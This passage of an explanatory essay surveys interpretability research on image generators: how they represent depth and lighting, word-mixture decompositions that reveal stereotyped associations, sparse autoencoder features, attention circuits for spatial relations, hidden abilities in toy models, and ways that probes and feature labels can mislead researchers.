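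A classifier can identify generated images without finding any errors in them, for example if the generator shows rooms from the front more often than real photographs do. Sarkar and colleagues found that such statistical differences helped, but the trained classifiers did better. Heat maps showed that the classifiers relied on areas with visible mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources. The generators therefore do make such mistakes, but the classifiers' scores don't measure how common they are.

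A network can have a useful map of depth and still make these mistakes, because correct perspective requires much greater precision. Suppose the top edge of a building starts 100 pixels above the horizon and should reach it 400 pixels away. If the generator draws the edge 2 degrees too flat, the edge reaches the horizon 469 pixels away, and the building no longer shares a vanishing point with its neighbours. But the edge drifts by only about 2 pixels over any 60 pixels, and everything in the street stays in the right order from near to far. Some of the activations that Chen and colleagues probed formed a grid of 16 × 16 cells for a picture 512 pixels wide. Sarkar and colleagues likewise suggest that generators have trouble coordinating fine detail over long distances.

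The two studies used different models, so they don't prove that a single network both represented depth and made the mistakes. But they show why it would be risky to infer that a generator has no representation of depth because it produced a crooked building.

### Light and shadow in newer models

Sarkar and colleagues ended their title with "for now", but newer models have improved less than one might expect. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2, on indoor photographs that contained a grey ball. The researchers covered the ball with a flat grey disc, asked each model to draw a matte ball in its place, worked out the direction of the light from the shading, and compared the result with the real ball.

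The median error was 11 degrees for the best model, FLUX.1 Fill from November 2024, and 35 degrees for the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. Errors were small when the light came from the front, but averaged 42 degrees when it came from above and behind. Giroux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people began to notice inconsistent lighting only when it was off by about 30 to 40 degrees, so viewers would probably miss most of these errors. The researchers suggest that developers may be training models to make attractive pictures instead of physically accurate ones.

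Each photograph had room for two balls, and a nearby lamp lights two places from slightly different directions. For 12 of the 16 models, the difference in lighting direction between the two generated balls was typically within 5 degrees of the real difference. This suggests that the models do more than copy the brightness of the immediate surroundings.

In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each of several hundred photographs and asked the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to put a shadow back, without specifying a direction. Three people who judged the results blind found the direction correct in 85.9 percent of scenes. Vision-language models did much worse when asked whether the missing shadow should fall to the left, to the right or downwards. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 51 percent, while people scored 86 percent and guessing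 would score 33 percent.

The vision-language models did better when FLUX drew the shadow and they only had to read its direction, with the average for 19 open models rising from 36 to 59 percent. When the researchers replaced FLUX's choice with a random direction, accuracy fell to chance, so the useful information came from FLUX. A chatbot's failure to answer a question about light is therefore poor evidence of what an image generator can do with light. Morita and colleagues conclude that generators already contain this knowledge about light. Their pictures show that FLUX's shadows depend on the lighting in the photograph, but not how the network represents that lighting, since the researchers didn't look inside it.

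Image generators still make errors in scenes that require more exact optics. *Refracting Reality* (2025) describes a glass sphere that FLUX.1-dev drew in a karaoke room. The sphere's colours suited the room, but the television and speakers that should have been visible through it were missing. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a method for correcting perspective, uses 50 street scenes from the same model, all chosen for their faults. They show that FLUX.1-dev can get vanishing points wrong, but not how often it does.

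### The words behind a concept

Depth is a property that researchers thought of in advance. Conceptor, which Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) presented in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, searches for unexpected ties by breaking a concept into other words. For a concept such as "nurse", it replaces the initial list of numbers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder with a weighted mixture,

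w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀,

where each w is the list for one word in the vocabulary and each α is a positive weight.

To find the weights, the researchers generate 100 pictures of the concept and add noise to them. A small network assigns a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries, and they train this network until Stable Diffusion can remove the noise well with the weighted mixture of entries as its prompt. An extra term in the training keeps the mixture close to its 50 most heavily weighted words. To explain a single picture, the researchers drop one word at a time, regenerate the picture from the same seed, and leave the word out permanently if the result hardly changes.

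Some of the mixtures were easy to understand once people saw them. The mixture for a picture of a snake combined "twisted" and "gecko", the one for a camel included "cashmere" for its coat, and the one for sweet peppers included "fingers", which have a similar shape. The mixture for "crane" included "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine. When Chefer and colleagues removed "Trump" from a picture of a president, the result looked like Barack Obama.

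Other mixtures contained stereotypes. "Secretary" included "wife" and "girl", "opera singer" included "obese", and "journalist" included "jews". Chefer and colleagues note that associations like the last one may not be visible in the pictures, so an audit that counted what the pictures showed could miss them.

It is less clear what an invisible tie means. Stable Diffusion doesn't add up 50 other words when someone types "journalist", so the mixture is a different way of producing similar pictures. A word can also have an unexpected effect in a mixture. "Link" on its own produces a video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. The list is best treated as a set of hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing one weight and seeing how the pictures change, as they did with the stork. If changing the weight of "jews" had no effect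 on any picture of a journalist, there would be little reason to say that the model uses the tie.

The lists also depend partly on chance. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with three sets of pictures and three random starting points, 72 to 80 percent of the ten words with the largest weights stayed the same. Anyone claiming that a model reproduces a particular stereotype should therefore check that the word reappears across runs.

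### Features inside the network

Conceptor can find only connections that single words can express. Sparse autoencoders, which Bohacek, Fel and colleagues used to compare finished images, don't need a vocabulary and can also decompose the generator's own activations. Researchers use them because of the superposition hypothesis. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as the idea that a network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by using only a few of those concepts at a time.

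In the notation of *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the autoencoder turns the activations x into features h and then rebuilds them:

h = S(Wx + b), rebuilt x = Vh + c.

S switches off all but the strongest features, and each column of V is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close to the originals as possible.

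For example, two activations can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. A sparse autoencoder tends to give the single-feature answer because its training favors using few features. The network may well work that way too, but only an intervention can show whether it uses that direction as a single feature.

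Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1. The features were easier to interpret than individual neurons, and adding them to the activations changed the pictures. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion's text encoder and changes features before the encoded text reaches the denoising network. An engineer could use that method to investigate why the doctors are male. If suppressing the features for "man" in the encoding of "a doctor" greatly reduced the number of men, the text encoder would be contributing to the association. If the number stayed the same, the engineer would look for the cause in the denoising network.

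DreamReader, the toolkit from March 2026, puts several of these methods in one program. It can train sparse autoencoders, locate the parts of a model that affect a concept, steer activations, and "stitch" two models together by translating one's activations into the other's. In one demonstration, Prakash and colleagues took a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and subtracted its activations for "a photo of a man" from those for "a photo of a Black man". They translated the difference with a small network and added it to the original model, which then drew a Black man when the prompt mentioned only a man. It isn't surprising that the translation worked, because the modified model began as a copy of the original. The paper illustrates the method with only two pairs of pictures.

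A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced these connections in a fast version of FLUX.1. They replaced some of the network's layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. This let them calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one, such as a feature for a cat's eyes. They then strengthened or suppressed the most important contributors while the model generated a picture.

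In ten of these experiments, annotators compared pictures from the same seed, with and without the intervention, and answered a fixed question without knowing which was which. Much of this research lacks that safeguard. One experiment concerned an object's tendency to appear in a particular colour. Changing the features found by tracing corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time.

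Each of these graphs explains one feature at one place and one denoising step, not a whole image. Mazur and colleagues looked at about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies. They write that they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded, which reduces the risk of picking out lucky results. But the case studies don't show how much of the rest of the network would be as easy to explain.

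### Two ways to put a square above a circle

The clearest comparison between outputs and mechanisms comes from small models that researchers trained themselves. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) taught diffusion transformers to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square is above blue circle". Some models used T5, a text encoder pretrained on large amounts of text. T5 mixes information between words, so its numbers for "circle" also reflect the rest of the sentence. Other models received a fixed list of random numbers for each word, plus the word's position in the sentence.

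Both kinds of model learned the task about equally well. In the models with random word numbers, the researchers found a two-stage circuit of attention heads, which are units that pass information from certain words to certain parts of the picture. The first head responds to the word "above" and marks the upper part of the canvas. The second then responds to "square" and helps to draw a square in the marked area. Cutting the first head off from the relation words reduced the share of correctly placed shapes from 67 to 33 percent, while doing the same to other heads had little effect.

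In the T5 models, hiding the word "above" from the denoising network made little difference, but hiding the name of the second shape, such as "circle", cut accuracy by 50 percent. T5 had already encoded the spatial relation in its vector for that name. To confirm this, the researchers subtracted the component for one relation from the vector and added a stronger component for another. The shapes moved to match the new relation and kept their colours.

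A user who always wrote prompts in the standard form would have had no reason to suspect that the models worked so differently. Small changes in wording exposed the difference, as these shares of correctly placed shapes show:

| Form of the prompt | Random word numbers | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| red square is above blue circle | 84% | 81% |
| red square is above the blue circle | 86% | 50% |
| the red square is above the blue circle | 83% | 53% |

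With the second form, the T5 model placed the first shape an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second in pictures 128 pixels wide, although the prompts asked for left and right equally often. Adding "the" apparently changed T5's numbers for the second shape, and the denoising network treated part of that change as a spatial instruction.

Someone with only query access could have discovered this weakness, but the pictures would also have fit other explanations, such as a general failure on prompts of unfamiliar length. To find the actual cause, the researchers had to hide individual words from the network and edit T5's numbers. They can also explain why the other models tolerate the extra word, since those models read "above" directly.

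It is uncertain how much of this applies to larger systems. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, which other researchers had trained on ordinary pictures. In that model, both the relation words and the names of the objects carried spatial information, and a few attention heads were strongly associated with placement.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

PixArt-Sigma has these heads even though it is bad at placing objects. It had more than negligible success with only eight of 30 object pairs. Someone who tested only the other 22 might have concluded that it had no mechanism for spatial relations.

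In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles that were large and red, large and blue, or small and red, then tested whether the models could draw a small blue one, a combination missing from the training pictures. At one stage of training, ordinary prompts still failed, but the researchers could get small blue circles by adjusting the model's internal version of the prompt or by raising the prompt's blue value above its usual level. Ordinary prompts started to work only after further training.

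The interventions did not supply the ability on their own, because the same interventions failed earlier in training. The model must have learned something in between that made them work. These were toy models, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that large generators also have hidden abilities. Research on attempts to erase concepts from image generators also suggests that a concept can remain in the weights after ordinary prompts stop producing it.

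One picture of a small blue circle proves that a system can draw one, but a thousand failures don't prove that it can't, because other prompts or settings might work. For example, Balestri's audit found no Black faces in 1,600 pictures from Gemini's image model. This shows what users get when they ask for "a person", but almost nothing about what the network can represent.

### When the tools mislead

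Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same data from the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. Because the network was the same each time, the differences came from training the autoencoders. A feature that appears in just one run may still be useful for changing pictures, but it would be rash to call it one of the network's own concepts. Researchers who study image generators can train several autoencoders and give more weight to features that recur.

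Interventions can mislead as well. Suppose one activation records the depth of the doctor but no later layer uses it, while a second is always 0 but would move the doctor if it changed. A probe that adds the two together reads the depth perfectly, because the second adds nothing. To raise the estimate by 2, a researcher might add 1 to each. The doctor then moves, but only because the edit changed the second activation, which is normally inactive. The probe and the intervention both work, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the recorded depth. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described cases like this in language models in 2023.

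Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe produced the desired output, so their edits could have worked partly in this way. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the edited pictures often showed a recognisable object near the intended place, not just a disturbed scene. A stricter test would copy activations from a real run in which the object was already in the new position, so that the network received only values it produces itself.

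Researchers also decide what to look for and what to call it. Chen and colleagues chose depth and foreground objects before training their probes, and a probe for depth can't show whether the network organises scenes in some other way. With sparse autoencoders, researchers name a feature after finding it, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. Kong and colleagues warn that such interpretations can be subjective without a firmer basis, and they propose causal minimality as that basis.

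A label is more convincing if it correctly predicts when the feature will be active in new pictures. Suppose a feature is active in most pictures of male doctors and a researcher calls it "man". It might instead respond to short hair, a tie or a dark suit. The researcher can generate women with short hair in dark suits and men with long hair in hospital scrubs, then have someone who hasn't been told the label record which pictures activate the feature. If it responds to the women and not to the men, "man" is the wrong label, even if suppressing the feature had produced more female doctors.
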